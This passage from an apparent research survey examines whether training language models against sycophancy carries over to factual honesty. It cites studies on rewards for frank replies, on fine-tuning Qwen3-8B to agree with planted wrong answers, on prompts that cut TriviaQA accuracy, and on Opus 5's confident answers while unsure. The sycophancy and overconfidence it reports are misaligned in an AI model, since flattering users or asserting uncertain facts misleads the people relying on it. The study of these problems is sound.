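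In principle, a developer could use the same reward for reviews of business plans, though Mytsyk and colleagues tested only factual questions. It would work less well on a model that always flatters. If every reply called the tea plan brilliant and predicted that the others would too, the predicted share of such replies would match the actual share, and every reply would score zero. There would be no frank reply for training to reinforce. The reward also encourages a model to state what it believes, so it would do little for a model like Sycophantic Suze, whose belief is too favourable.

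### From frankness to factual honesty

If both kinds of honesty came from a single trait, training a model to defer to users should also make it less honest on factual questions. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* tested the part of this prediction that concerns calibration. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. A model needs good calibration to abstain when it is likely to be wrong.

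To measure calibration, researchers sort answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers × |accuracy − confidence|)

For example, suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 75% of them right, then gives 40 answers with 60% confidence and gets 65% of them right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.11.

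During training, Qwen3-8B gained one point for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, lost one for contradicting it, and gained 0.2 for hedging. Confident wording added up to half a point. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions with no user opinion, the model's calibration error rose from 0.097 to 0.103. A control model trained on correct trivia answers scored 0.099. The *p*-value for the rise was 0.38, so a difference at least this large would appear about 38% of the time if the training had no effect.

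This weakly supports the view that deference and factual honesty are separate. The 95% interval for the trained model's error runs from 0.082 to 0.135, so the test could easily have missed a moderate change. It is also unclear how much more deferential the training made the model. A larger rise in error would have been hard to interpret too, because the reward for confident wording could have caused it even if sycophancy had no effect.

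Instructing a model against sycophancy can make its feedback less positive but also make its factual answers less accurate. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, a persona told to be objective was much less likely than the ordinary assistant to judge work more positively after the user claimed it as their own or praised it. The gentle instruction that Shapira and colleagues used also made feedback less positive, but it lowered accuracy on the general-knowledge questions of TriviaQA from 62.4% to 37.2% in Llama and from 39.6% to 22.4% in Qwen2.5. The models probably still had the knowledge, since their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder exam, barely changed. They may have questioned or hedged instead of answering. Pruning the weights behind deference changed TriviaQA accuracy by less than a percentage point.

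A later model, Opus 5, gives another reason for doubt, because closer adherence to principles that include honesty did not reliably make it more honest about the limits of its knowledge. According to Anthropic, Opus 5 adheres particularly closely to the constitution, which the company also used to grade relationship advice. Yet its hallucinations increased slightly, and it stated answers confidently while unsure surprisingly often.

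Some evidence, mainly a company's comparison of successive models, suggests that training against sycophancy in one kind of personal advice carries over to other kinds. There is less evidence that training a model to give frank feedback also makes it more honest about facts, because none of these studies did that training and then measured, against a control, how often the model invented facts.
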